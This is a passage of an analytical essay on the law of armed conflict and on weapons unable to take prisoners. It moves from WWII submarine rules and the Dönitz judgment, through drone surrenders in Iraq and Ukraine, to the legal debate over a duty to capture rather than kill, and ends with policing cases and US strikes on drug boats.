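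In 1930 governments meeting in London restated the old rule instead. Article 22 of their treaty, which the Swedish legal database lagen.nu reproduces, binds submarines to the same rules as surface ships. A warship may not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refuses to stop or actively resists a search. Lifeboats count as safe only if the sea and weather allow it and either land is near or another vessel is there to take people on board. The London Protocol of 6 November 1936 repeated the rule word for word. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties and describes the Protocol as still in force. Germany joined too, and according to Hansard (1935), the minister in charge of the Royal Navy had told Parliament a year earlier that Germany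 had agreed never again to wage unrestricted submarine warfare.

The words about another vessel let a submarine with no room for prisoners comply if somebody nearby has room. Without such help it usually could not. A 1932 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* stated that an ordinary submarine, unaided in the open sea, cannot provide a place of safety. The article also argued that a merchant captain who expects the submarine to torpedo his ship anyway and leave everyone adrift is justified in taking extreme risks to get away.

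Suppose a ship that runs escapes four times in ten, and a torpedo kills half the people on any ship that doesn't escape. Each person aboard a fleeing ship then has a 30 per cent chance of dying. Stopping is better if the submarine can put everyone somewhere safe. If it can only leave them in open boats in mid-Atlantic, where perhaps 40 per cent will die, running is safer. The submarine's lack of space therefore gave crews a reason to flee, but a ship that persistently refused to stop lost the Protocol's protection and could lawfully be sunk with them aboard.

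### How the Nuremberg tribunal judged Dönitz

In practice, the rule did not last through the Second World War. In 1939 Karl Dönitz, who commanded Germany's submarines, ordered captains not to rescue the crews of sunken ships. According to the part of the order quoted in Nuremberg.media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021), captains were to disregard the weather and the distance from land, which determined whether lifeboats were safe under the Protocol, and care only for their own vessel and its next success.

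Some captains rescued people anyway. In September 1942 the submarine U-156 torpedoed the British liner Laconia and found it was carrying prisoners of war from Italy, Germany's ally. The crew took survivors aboard, towed lifeboats and broadcast an appeal for other ships to help without attacking, but an American bomber attacked them. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* gives this as the background to Dönitz's further order forbidding rescue attempts. A submarine could rescue survivors as well as sink ships or ignore them, but only while its enemies let it stay on the surface.

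At Nuremberg the prosecution charged Dönitz with unrestricted submarine warfare in breach of the 1936 Protocol. The defence argued that a submarine's safety comes before rescue, and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. According to the text on the French history site PHDN, the judges answered, "This may be so, but the Protocol is explicit." Under its terms, a commander who cannot rescue the people on a merchant ship may not sink it and should let it pass.

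This is probably the clearest court ruling on a weapon that cannot take a step the law requires. The judges accepted that the submarine could not comply, and concluded that its captain had to leave the ship alone. By the same reasoning, wherever the law requires a drone's user to challenge or capture someone before using force, a drone that can do neither would have to fly on.

The Nuremberg judges did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on British merchant ships, because Britain had armed the ships, put them in convoys with warships, told them to report submarines by radio and ordered them to ram submarines where they could. The judges did find him guilty over neutral ships that his crews sank without warning in declared zones, but decided that the evidence did not prove he had ordered the killing of survivors.

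The Nuremberg judges did not base any of Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the London rules on submarine warfare. He received ten years for other crimes. The judges cited a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited written answers from the American admiral Chester Nimitz, who stated that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Dönitz's lawyer had asked for those answers to show that the American navy read the London rules exactly as the German navy did. In a closing speech that the Nuremberg Trials Project has published, the defence added that the 1930 treaty had dropped the criminal penalties proposed in 1922, and inferred that the naval powers did not think criminal law could solve the problem.

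No court accepted that a weapon's limits excuse its user, and states have left the Protocol in force. But enforcement weakened because the winners had fought in the same way. Critics of armed drones can cite the ruling to argue that avoidable killing is unlawful, although the rule protected merchant crews, who were mostly civilians, and never covered warships. Their opponents can reply that three navies found the weapon too useful to give up and that nobody was imprisoned for breaking the rule.

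### The Apache near Baghdad

The rule for merchant ships was written out in advance. A helicopter crew over Iraq had to ask for theirs by radio.

On 22 February 2007 a US Apache helicopter with the call sign Crazyhorse 18 attacked insurgents who had taken part in a mortar attack near Baghdad. WikiLeaks published the military log of the incident in 2010. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *US Apache guns down surrendering insurgents* (2011), the crew fired its 30mm gun, the men drove north in a dump truck, the crew fired again, and the men "came out wanting to surrender". The crew held off and asked what to do. A military lawyer answered that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and remained valid targets, and the crew received clearance to attack.

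Common Dreams (2010) quotes more of the log. Before the clearance came, the men had got back into the truck and were driving north again. The crew fired a Hellfire missile at the truck and missed. The men ran into a shack. The crew got approval to attack that too and destroyed it, killing both men.

The legal advice was at best too general, because it covered all aircraft whatever the circumstances. Leigh (2010) reported in the Guardian that a leading expert on military law questioned it. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte, in Articles of War, cite it as an example of the strict view, and note that Sir Adam Roberts, a British scholar of the laws of war, called such a reading "dogmatic". Most lawyers hold a more flexible view, under which the legal adviser would have needed to know how far away the nearest patrol was and how long the helicopter could stay overhead.

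The advice left out a better argument for attacking, which is that a surrendering man loses his protection if he tries to escape, and these men had driven off. But the crew seems to have thought they had come out with empty hands, and nobody had taken them prisoner or told them to stay where they were. A patrol could have shouted at them to lie down, but the helicopter crew had no agreed signal for this, so it is hard to say whether the men were escaping or had concluded that the crew would not accept their surrender.

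Enemy soldiers had surrendered to American helicopters before. Groups of North Vietnamese soldiers did so during the Vietnam War, according to Common Dreams. A closer comparison comes from the same battalion, the 1st of the 227th Aviation Regiment. According to the military website We Are The Mighty, its crews saw Iraqi tank soldiers showing flags of surrender on the road out of Kuwait in 1991, held their fire and let American ground troops take them prisoner. Like the later crew, they could not have landed and handcuffed anybody, but in 1991 ground troops were on the way and nobody had ruled that surrender to an aircraft was impossible.

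Better recognition would not have saved the two men in 2007. The pilots had understood what they wanted and reported it correctly.

### White flags for a drone with no weapons

Soldiers may first have surrendered to an uncrewed aircraft in the same 1991 war. The Pioneer was a small, unarmed American drone with a camera, and battleships used it to direct their guns. According to NAVAIR's *Pioneer plots a course to the Smithsonian*, the crew of USS Wisconsin deliberately flew one low over Iraqi positions on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait City, after a bombardment. The Iraqi soldiers recognised its engine noise, expected more one-ton shells, and waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets. The Smithsonian National Air and Space Museum, which has the drone, adds that American ground troops later captured the soldiers.

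Sources disagree about the story. The museum refers to several soldiers, but a US Navy history of the war gives hundreds and credits the drone of a different battleship, USS Missouri. The blog post *Drone of the Day* calls the anecdote "completely debunked" and refers readers to its author's book *Unmanned*. Muddled details are common in war stories and don't show that nothing happened. The US Navy's description of the Pioneer also says that people signalled to the drones of every unit that flew them, "possibly" offering to surrender. It seems likely that some Iraqis did try to surrender to a Pioneer, but the famous version may simplify what happened.

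If the account is roughly right, a drone that could only watch served as a warning. The operators made sure the Iraqis could hear it, and the Iraqis had already learned that shelling followed. The earlier shelling also gave them good reason to think that a person was watching through the drone's camera.

### How to follow a quadcopter

Ukraine has created a procedure for Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. In November 2022 a Ukrainian drone filmed a Russian soldier in the Donbas throwing down his weapon, raising his hands and following the drone to a place where troops captured him. The Ukrainian official Petro Yatsenko said in the Deccan Herald that nobody had planned this surrender, and that its success made the military think they could expand on the idea. *Russian soldiers may surrender to Ukrainian drones* (Balachuk, 2022) reports that on 13 December the General Staff published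 a video in Russian with instructions for doing so.

A soldier who wants to surrender first contacts a Ukrainian project called "I Want to Live" by phone or Telegram and receives coordinates. He goes there and waits for a quadcopter, then faces it with both hands raised. The operator shows that he has understood by moving the drone up and down. The drone then flies slowly in one direction, and the soldier follows it on foot until he meets Ukrainian troops. If its battery runs out, the Ukrainian defence ministry's National Resistance Center says the soldier should wait for a second drone and follow it.

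The machine needs almost no special equipment for this. Any quadcopter can bob up and down, and the movement works as an intermediate response because both people know beforehand what it means. The first premise, that such weapons can only watch, ignore or kill, therefore depends on more than hardware. A force can give a drone another option by agreeing on signals and posting soldiers at the end of the route, and it can lose that option just as easily by moving the soldiers.

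It is unclear how often the procedure works. The Ukrainian defence ministry counted 1.2 million inquiries to the project between September 2022 and early 2023, while Articles of War's *The “I Want to Live” Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023), from about the same time, mentions several thousand contacts. The larger figure covers "various channels" and presumably includes people who only looked. By then the ministry had shown one soldier who had certainly surrendered to a drone. Not all callers wanted to surrender, and some asked how they could do it later. Russia has blocked the project's numbers and threatened to punish soldiers who call them.

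The method is still in use, though. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, reports that leaflets dropped on Russian positions increasingly explain how to surrender to a drone. Soldiers have also surrendered to drones without arranging it first. In one recent case, Ukrainian units said, drone pilots spotted a Russian who had written on cardboard that he wanted to live and asked them to take him prisoner. The pilots sent him instructions, and troops detained him. I Want to Live advises soldiers who cannot get in touch beforehand to walk to the nearest Ukrainian position with their hands raised, carrying a white cloth if possible, and shout in Ukrainian that they surrender.

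Lawyers have had to decide when a soldier surrendering to a drone stops being a lawful target. David Wallace and Shane Reeves, who have both led the teaching of law at West Point, argue in Articles of War that messaging Ukraine's surrender project does not protect him. If he is back in his trench the next day, Ukrainian troops may lawfully attack him there. He becomes hors de combat when he meets the drone, puts down his weapon and follows the drone.

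Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte go further, arguing that the operator already controls the man at that moment, so he is a prisoner of war before any Ukrainian soldier has touched him. They point out that twenty Russians could surrender to one medic, who could hardly stop them if they changed their minds. If they are right, his captors must give him food, shelter and medical care while he is still between the lines, and they ask whether Ukraine might have to drop supplies to him if he cannot move on for a long time. On the strict view, his surrender is only pending until he reaches the troops, and anyone may legally shoot him on the way. They find it hard to imagine Ukraine shooting him after inviting him to surrender, which is reasonable when the drone's operator and the soldiers along the route are following the same plan.

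### When the operator can see the tourniquet

Operators using the same sort of drone have also killed men who clearly could no longer fight. The UN's *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (March 2025) concluded that both sides had committed war crimes by killing or wounding injured soldiers, mainly with exploding drones or explosives dropped from drones. In November 2023, Russian drones dropped explosives on six badly wounded Ukrainians, two of whom seemed to be wearing tourniquets. In a video that a Ukrainian unit circulated in December 2024, drone operators let a severely wounded Russian smoke a last cigarette and then killed him.

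The operators in that video had time and a good picture of a man who could not fight, and they could have flown away. They could not carry him to a hospital, which explains why they did not capture him but not why they killed him.

Soldiers who could easily have taken prisoners have also shot people who were surrendering. The Commission examined 32 incidents in which Russian troops killed or wounded 101 Ukrainians who were surrendering or already captured, mostly with small arms at close range. In one, five Russian soldiers surrounded a trench near Bakhmut and shot eight men as they climbed out and lay down. The Commission had earlier reported cases from 2022 in which Ukrainian troops shot surrendering Russians, but it knew of no new allegations of that kind.

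Orders seem to explain much of this. The Commission interviewed 48 deserters from the Russian forces. Eleven described direct orders or instructions not to take prisoners, and another 15 had heard of them from fellow soldiers. One deserter had heard an officer on the radio order his men to drop a grenade on a Ukrainian after learning that he was unarmed and waving a white cloth. Deserters are not a random sample and may have reasons to blame their commanders, but those interviewed served in different units and regions and recalled almost the same words. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately describes drone footage in which a voice orders Russian soldiers on the ground to "take no prisoners, shoot everyone". The Commission concluded that Russian forces were acting on a policy.

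The UN Human Rights Office has verified 129 executions of prisoners and others hors de combat by Russian forces since February 2022, according to a 2026 press release from United Nations in Ukraine. At least 16 captured men were executed between mid-November 2025 and January 2026. The true total is probably higher, because the evidence needed to verify an execution is rarely available on a battlefield. By early 2025, Ukrainian prosecutors were already investigating more than 196 such deaths.

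Drone operators have attacked civilians on a much larger scale. In October 2025 the UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported to the General Assembly on Russian attacks with short-range drones along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro river. It found that the attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population. Local authorities counted over 200 dead and 2,000 injured in three regions since July 2024. Operators chased people along streets, hit ambulances, and burned houses by breaking the roof with one drone and dropping an explosive through the hole with another. All these drones streamed live video, which in the Commission's view leaves "no doubt" about what their operators knew and intended. The Commission could not finish investigating Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas because it had no access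 and Russia did not answer its questions.

Some of the drones along the Dnipro hovered for a long time before they struck, which helped their operators find civilians. The operators treated signs of life, such as movement in a yard, as a reason to attack. Ronald Arkin argues that a machine can wait until it is sure, but he assumes that whoever controls it wants to spare civilians.

These attacks have become more common. Short-range drones killed 580 civilians and injured 3,295 in front-line areas in 2025, up from 226 and 1,528 the year before, according to UN figures in Ukrinform's *UN confirms over 15,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine*. Civilian casualties rose further between December 2025 and May 2026, and United Nations in Ukraine's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* lists short-range drones as the second main cause of the rise, after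 long-range weapons. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) reports at least 372 civilians killed and 1,981 injured by all weapons in October 2026, nearly twice as many as in October 2025.

### Same machine, different endings

We can't tell from these cases how often operators spare people. Ukraine publishes surrenders to encourage more of them, units on both sides publish killings to boast, and video of a drone flying away from a wounded man isn't worth sharing. But comparing cases that involve the same machine can show what else affected whether people were spared.

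The Apache battalion spared men in 1991 and killed others in 2007, and a quadcopter can lead one Russian to safety and drop a grenade on another. Neither aircraft could take prisoners without help from people on the ground or at sea, but its abilities did not determine whether someone was spared or killed. People were captured when such help was near and willing, as on Faylaka Island and at the end of the Ukrainian route. Near Baghdad, the crew hesitated and stopped to ask, and the lawyer's advice settled the matter. Many of the Russian killings were probably ordered. No order is known in the case of the last cigarette, and the operators may simply have wanted to kill the man.

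Being unable to take prisoners did not force anyone to kill in these cases, but it did mean they stood to lose more by showing mercy. A submarine captain who let a merchant ship pass let its cargo reach Britain, and a helicopter crew that spared two mortar men might face them again the next week. With the losses in the earlier worked example, a commander who spares a fighter loses more than three times as much when he cannot detain him. A person can decide to accept that loss, and some did, but commanders and lawyers have tended to look for a rule that lets them avoid it.

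With an autonomous weapon, no operator would decide whether to fire at the moment of attack, which could help or harm. Software that always held fire on anyone with raised hands or a tourniquet would not have killed the wounded smoker, and no officer could have changed that by radio. But software written to follow the lawyer's rule of 2007 would have attacked the two Iraqis without anyone first asking whether it should. The outcome would depend on what commanders put into the target profile, and the deserters' accounts suggest what some commanders would choose.

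## Whether the law requires capture when capture is possible

The fourth premise, that law or morality forbids avoidable killing, is hardest to defend when the target is an enemy fighter who has not surrendered. If an army may kill him wherever it finds him, it breaks no rule by sending a drone that cannot detain him. The drone's inability to detain him becomes legally relevant if the army must capture him when it easily can.

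Lawyers have argued about this since 2009, mostly because of a few pages in the ICRC's guidance on direct participation in hostilities.

### Section IX

The ICRC consulted about forty experts on when civilians lose their protection from attack. Section IX of its guidance went beyond that question to address how much force an attacker may use against people who have no such protection. The ICRC concluded that this force "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose". Schmitt, in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, thinks this section may have drawn more criticism from the experts than any other. Many of them, including Schmitt, asked the ICRC to remove their names, and in the end it listed none of them.

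The ICRC starts from two principles. *Military necessity* allows only the force that an army needs to make its enemy submit as soon as possible, with the least loss of life and resources. *Humanity* forbids harm that does not serve this purpose. In the ICRC's view, the two together mean that an army may do only what the situation requires, even when no treaty rule prohibits it from doing more.

One of the ICRC's examples is an unarmed man who sits in a restaurant and phones in targets to an enemy air force. He is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, so the other side may attack him. But if that side firmly controls the district, its soldiers may be able to arrest him at no extra risk to themselves or anyone else. The ICRC argues that killing him would then be unnecessary and therefore unlawful. Police from a nearby station could arrest him even though a drone overhead could not.

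The ICRC does not ask troops to take extra risks to capture an armed enemy, and it expects the rule to make little difference in large battles between organised armies. The rule matters more as an army gains control of an area, and most of all where soldiers pursue specific individuals in conditions close to peacetime policing.

The experts remained divided between those who held that attackers may kill only where capture is impossible and those who held that the law of armed conflict contains no duty to capture. According to the ICRC, however, nobody at the meetings claimed that troops must run greater risks to save an enemy's life, or that they may lawfully kill him where there is manifestly no need. If that is accurate, the two camps were closer than they appear in their later articles. But the account is the ICRC's own, and many participants disowned the outcome of the meetings.

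The guidance also cites a 2006 Israeli Supreme Court ruling on Israel's policy of killing suspected militants. The court held that soldiers may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities "if a less harmful means can be employed", such as arrest and trial. Soldiers need not attempt an arrest when it would put them in too much danger or would harm bystanders more than an attack would. The court expected arrest to be most practical under occupation, where the army controls the ground.

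The Israeli court's rule is stricter than the ICRC's because it implies that soldiers must accept some risk to capture someone. If a team could take a man alive nine times in ten but would lose a soldier in one raid out of fifty, the ICRC's rule would not require the raid, while the Israeli judges would have to decide whether the risk to the soldiers was too high.

### The commander in the shower

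Goodman (2013), in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, defends much the same rule but thinks the ICRC was wrong to base it on general principles, which are easy to dispute. He bases it instead on a treaty provision, Article 35 of Additional Protocol I, which forbids methods of warfare that cause unnecessary suffering. On his reading, unnecessary suffering includes a death that brings no military advantage.

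Goodman's examples are deliberately extreme. Special forces enter a house and find an enemy commander in the shower with his back to them. They could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the head. In another case, soldiers who have cleared a town find a fighter at the bottom of a well with a handgun, no food and no rope. Though in no hurry, they drop three grenades on him. Goodman's rule would forbid both killings. He leaves open whether it should still forbid the grenades if the soldiers wanted to save their energy for the next day, since that is at least a small military benefit.

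In a third example, planners conclude that capturing a man would be militarily easier than killing him, but the foreign ministry warns that holding him would damage relations with another country, so they decide to kill him. Goodman cites reporting that something similar happened in Washington under President Obama, where the lack of anywhere to detain terrorism suspects created an incentive to kill or release them. No change in weapon design could have supplied a place to hold them.

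In Lawfare, Goodman restated his claim in its most modest form, that attackers have a duty to capture when, for example, capture would work as well as killing and pose no risk to their own forces.

Goodman also reaches the same result through the definition of hors de combat. The Hague rules of 1899 and 1907 protected people whom an enemy had captured. The 1949 Convention on prisoners of war covered those who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy, and Article 41 of the 1977 Protocol covers anyone who "is in the power" of an adverse party. Goodman argues that each change widened the protection, and that Article 41 covers people whom nobody has yet seized. He relies on the ICRC's commentary, which treats a defenceless enemy as hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms. Land forces may have such a man at their mercy because they could force him to stop fighting at any time.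 On this reading, the law protects the commander in the shower even if he hasn't surrendered.

The moral case for requiring capture is easier to make than the legal one. In *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010), the law professor Gabriella Blum questions why belonging to an army should make a person liable to be killed at any moment of a war, whatever he is doing. A cook asleep behind the lines threatens nobody that night. She proposes that attackers should consider whether a soldier poses a real threat, and prefer capturing or disabling him to killing him when feasible. But she presents this as a change in how armies should understand the law. Goodman notes that she shares the critics' view of its history, in which the idea of a duty to capture came from one ICRC official, Jean Pictet, and won no support. Her article therefore supports the moral half of the fourth premise much better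 than the legal half.

### Why most military lawyers disagree

Schmitt denies that military necessity is a separate test. In his view, states already balanced necessity against humanity when they wrote the rules, so an attacker who has respected distinction, proportionality and precautions does not also have to ask whether the killing was necessary. The law allows for capture, he argues, by protecting anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. The attacker must therefore consider whether the target has given up, but not whether soldiers could have seized him.

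Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) argue in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* that an army fights an organisation, whereas a police officer deals with an individual and what that individual is about to do. Military necessity means whatever lawful measures are indispensable for making the enemy organisation submit quickly. Attacking one of its members serves that purpose even if he is harmless at the time. The law therefore presumes that he is a threat because of his membership, and lets soldiers use deadly force as a first resort until he is hors de combat.

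Three of the four authors had served more than twenty years each in the US Army, and their practical objections matter as much to them as their legal ones. American soldiers learn to fire three-round bursts at the centre of the body, because a partly disabled enemy can still shoot back. They argue that making soldiers stop to consider wounding or capturing an enemy would get some soldiers killed. It would also lead soldiers to be blamed, and to blame themselves, for decisions that a clear rule would have settled in advance. They point out that Additional Protocol I, which they consider the most humanitarian treaty in the field, contains no duty to use the least harmful means.

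Colonel Hays Parks, a US military lawyer who also withdrew from the ICRC's project, made the fiercest criticism in a 2010 article whose subtitle calls Section IX "legally incorrect". As the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities* recounts, he thought that being a combatant, or a civilian who joined the fighting, was enough to justify an attack on that person, and that this judgment already took account of necessity. He also argued from ballistics that even high-velocity bullets often fail to kill, so soldiers usually need overwhelming force just to put someone out of action. He suspected the ICRC of bringing police rules into war. That suspicion was reasonable, at least about the Israeli judgment, which discusses a European human-rights case about a police operation and draws on the proportionality test in Israel's domestic law.

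Corn and colleagues also note that the Israeli court treated the militants as civilians taking part in hostilities, so it never decided whether soldiers must try to capture members of an enemy force. Goodman cites the jurist Henri Meyrowitz on unnecessary death, but according to Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013), Meyrowitz was writing about weapons that make a disabled man's death inevitable after the battle. His argument would not protect someone whom soldiers chose to shoot instead of arresting.

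The practical objections of Parks and of Corn and colleagues are much weaker when the attacker is a machine, because it has no life to lose by hesitating. A machine that could seize people would also meet the ICRC's condition that capture add no risk to the attacker's troops more easily than a patrol does. But Schmitt's main point, that no state agreed to a duty to capture, applies to both machines and soldiers.

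The two sides come closest to agreeing about people who are already helpless. In *Wound, capture, or kill* (2013), his reply to Goodman, Schmitt again rejects any duty to wound or capture. But he would treat fighters whom their enemy has "effectively captured" as hors de combat, and he accepts that this would often have the same result as Goodman's rule. The man in the shower would probably live under either approach. Corn and colleagues keep the older view that an able-bodied enemy has to show that he is surrendering.

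### What armies do, and why they say they do it

A rule that no treaty spells out can still bind states as custom, but only if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. Goodman concedes that this is a weak point in his case. Armies often capture people they could have killed, but his critics reply that armies do this because prisoners provide information or because killing insurgents angers their relatives.

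The best-known American statement fits the critics' explanation. In 2011 John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said the administration had an "unqualified preference" for capturing suspected terrorists whenever possible, and he said this was because of the information they could provide. He called capture a preference, which is weaker than an obligation, and governments choose such words carefully.

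Goodman also cites the cards that set out when soldiers may open fire. Under a British card from 2003, they may fire only at a person who is endangering life, and only if there is no other way to prevent the danger. But the card is guidance for personnel who carry arms on duty, and such rules mainly govern self-defence, so they are weak evidence of what the same soldiers may do to an identified enemy in battle.

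Israel and Colombia provide better evidence, though they are only two states. Goodman reads Colombia's 2009 military manual as stricter than the ICRC's guidance, because it excuses soldiers from restraint only where the risks would be unacceptable or the operation would become less effective. Both countries were fighting armed groups in places where their armies often had a good deal of control, which is where the ICRC expects its rule to matter most.

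Nils Melzer, the ICRC lawyer who wrote the guidance, answered the demand for evidence by objecting that Parks himself had not produced a single example of a state claiming the right to use manifestly excessive force. That is a fair point, but states have little reason to announce such a right, so the absence of such claims is poor evidence of a duty.

The critics are probably right that the law does not require capturing an ordinary fighter who is still free to act. No treaty plainly requires his enemy to capture him, and the states that prefer capture mostly explain it as policy. The case for a duty is much stronger when the person is helpless and within reach, since even Schmitt reaches the same result by different reasoning.

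### A duty that a drone never triggers

These versions of the duty make little difference to a drone on its own, because each applies only where capture is feasible, and a drone that can only observe, ignore or kill cannot capture anybody. A drone also hasn't "effectively captured" a man who can walk into the next cellar when it leaves. The commentary's example of people at the mercy of superior firepower concerns land forces. A fighter in the open may therefore have better legal protection with five soldiers around him than with a drone above him, although he cannot resist either.

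Like the Rendulic rule, this would reward armies for sending weapons with fewer options. To prevent that, the duty would have to bind the people who choose the weapon. Goodman writes that an individual soldier should perhaps not have to make split-second choices between wounding and killing, but that planners could still be at fault if they put soldiers in a position where the only force available is excessive. His example is a unit that has only machine guns to clear unarmed civilians off a bridge.

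Goodman offers this as one possible form of the rule and gives little evidence that states accept it. The ICRC's condition about risk would also excuse most planners, because sending a patrol instead of a drone nearly always puts soldiers in more danger. Planners would be at fault mainly where soldiers or police were already close enough to make an easy arrest, as in the restaurant, which is almost never the case on the front line in eastern Ukraine.

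Drones kill in wars against armed groups as well as in wars between states. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips 2021) describes campaigns against such groups in which intelligence officers build a file on a named person, with his movements, contacts and finances. These files resemble arrest warrants more than traditional target lists. The more a war consists of hunting individuals in places the army controls, the harder it is to explain why the rules for arresting people should not apply.

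### Gibraltar, 1988

In police work, the duty to capture instead of kill where possible is settled. Schmitt accepts that human-rights law imposes it, mainly in peacetime but also in some situations where an occupying army is keeping order. *McCann v United Kingdom*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 1995, is the leading case on what the duty means for the people who plan an operation.

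On 6 March 1988 British special forces shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. Intelligence officers expected the three to set off a car bomb, and had told the soldiers that any of them might detonate it by pressing a button. When the suspects made sudden movements, the soldiers thought they were reaching for the button and fired repeatedly at close range. None of the three had a weapon or a detonator, and their car in Gibraltar contained no bomb. Police later found explosives in another car, in Spain.

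Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may kill only where this is "absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as defending people from violence. Corn and colleagues cite McCann v. United Kingdom to show how far police rules differ from those of war, and they quote the court's explanation that this test of necessity is stricter than the one the Convention applies to most other rights. The judges accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot, and did not find that the soldiers' own actions breached the right to life. By ten votes to nine, they found that the authorities had breached it in how they planned and controlled the operation.

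The authorities could have stopped the suspects at the Gibraltar border but let them cross. They had not allowed for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong, and had passed guesses to the soldiers as near certainties. The soldiers were trained to keep shooting until a suspect was dead. Because they believed what they had been told, they had almost no choice left by the time they faced the three suspects in the street. The court held the state responsible for putting them in that position.

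The nine dissenting judges warned against hindsight. If police had arrested the suspects at the border, they might not have had enough evidence to hold them, and the group could have tried again. This objection is serious, and the vote was narrow, but even the dissenters thought it relevant whether the planning had been reasonable.

*McCann* establishes for policing a rule that Goodman could only propose for war. A police commander who sends a lethal-only drone to deal with a suspect cannot defend the killing just by saying the drone had no other way to stop him. The court would ask why the commander sent it, and whether officers could have arrested the suspect an hour earlier. The Nuremberg judges reasoned similarly about submarines that could not take a merchant crew to safety.

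The case does not make every lethal-only weapon unlawful in police hands. A police marksman has only a rifle, but other officers at the scene can call on the suspect to surrender and arrest him. In Dallas in 2016, police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. The robot could not have arrested him, but negotiators had already talked to him for hours, and a human decided to detonate the charge. The legal test covers the whole operation, so a weapon's inability to call for surrender or make an arrest matters most when nobody else at the scene can do either.

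### Machines on police duty

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) applies the law-enforcement standard to autonomous weapons. Under that standard, force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort for protecting life. The organisation argues that such weapons would have serious difficulty meeting each requirement. They could miss cues such as tone of voice, they lack the judgment to weigh one harm against another, and they could not talk to a person well enough to defuse the situation. People might also panic or otherwise behave differently in front of a machine, which might mistake this for a threat.

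Most of this is the complaint about bad judgment, but the point about defusing a situation concerns the robot's options. A robot with a speaker and a good language model can talk to a suspect, perhaps more patiently than a tired officer. But if it can only fly away or kill, someone else still has to arrest a suspect who agrees to come quietly.

Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In war, the law sometimes lets an attacker act against a category of people, such as all members of the enemy's army. A target profile can describe a category, so Brehm sees some scope for autonomous weapons in war. Human-rights law requires the state to justify force against each individual in his particular circumstances, which leaves extremely little scope for such weapons. Brehm concludes that outside the conduct of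 hostilities, a human must be continuously and personally engaged in every use of force.

Brehm's requirement is about human involvement, so it rules out even some machines that have many options. Adding pepper spray to a machine would not satisfy the requirement if the machine still selected whom to spray without human involvement.

Under occupation, both bodies of law can apply on the same street. A soldier may be fighting insurgents and, an hour later, dispersing a crowd. Brehm therefore wants people to keep enough control over the weapon to determine in time which rules apply and change the operation accordingly. A patrol can swap its rifles for shields, but a lethal-only drone that was lawful against the insurgents can lawfully only watch the crowd or leave, unless someone's life is in danger.

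*Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems* collects reports by the UN's special rapporteurs on unlawful killings, who worried about this before such drones were common. In 2013 Christof Heyns predicted that some states would want armed drones for border patrols, operations against organised crime and crowd control. He later warned that both remotely operated and autonomous weapons were making the use of force impersonal, in policing as well as in war.

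In 2010 his predecessor, Philip Alston, addressed the most obvious excuse for killing a suspect abroad by drone, that the state had no means of capturing the suspect and could not get the local government to do it. Alston accepted that this was possible in theory. He compared it with the ticking bomb scenario used to justify torture, a rare emergency that becomes a standing exception once officials accept it. He concluded that outside armed conflict, a targeted killing by drone is almost never likely to be legal.

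East Germany fitted its border with tens of thousands of automatic weapons that fired metal fragments along the fence when somebody disturbed a wire. They could not identify who had disturbed it or arrest that person. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had been entitled to convict former East German leaders over deaths at the border. The court considered the mines and automatic guns, together with the orders to guards to protect the border at all costs, a flagrant violation of the right to life.

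### Two ways to stop a speedboat

Since September 2025 the United States has used both lethal strikes and arrests against suspected drug smugglers at sea. Because humans ordered the strikes, the comparison concerns the options a government chooses to use, not autonomy.

The first strike, on 2 September 2025, killed eleven people on a boat in the Caribbean. By the end of the year, more than 30 strikes there and in the eastern Pacific had killed more than 100 people, and the strikes continued in 2026. The crews received no order to stop, and nobody searched the boats before the strikes.

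The US Coast Guard has stopped similar boats for decades by escalating in steps. A helicopter or small boat signals the crew to halt. If they keep going, a marksman fires warning shots and then shoots out the engines. Officers board the boat, search it and detain the crew. The Coast Guard announced in October 2025 that it had made 34 such seizures in the eastern Pacific since early August, taking more than 45 tonnes of cocaine and detaining 86 suspects. It was therefore still making arrests while other American forces were destroying boats in some of the same waters.

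President Trump's administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it had designated as terrorist organisations, and that the smugglers were unlawful combatants. If so, the administration could rely on the view of Schmitt and of Corn and colleagues that attackers need not try to capture enemy fighters. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that the strikes violated human-rights law and called for them to stop. Many legal scholars deny that there is an armed conflict, because smuggling drugs, even deadly ones, is not fighting. On that view, the law-enforcement standard applies, and the strikes did not meet that standard unless the people on board were about to kill someone.

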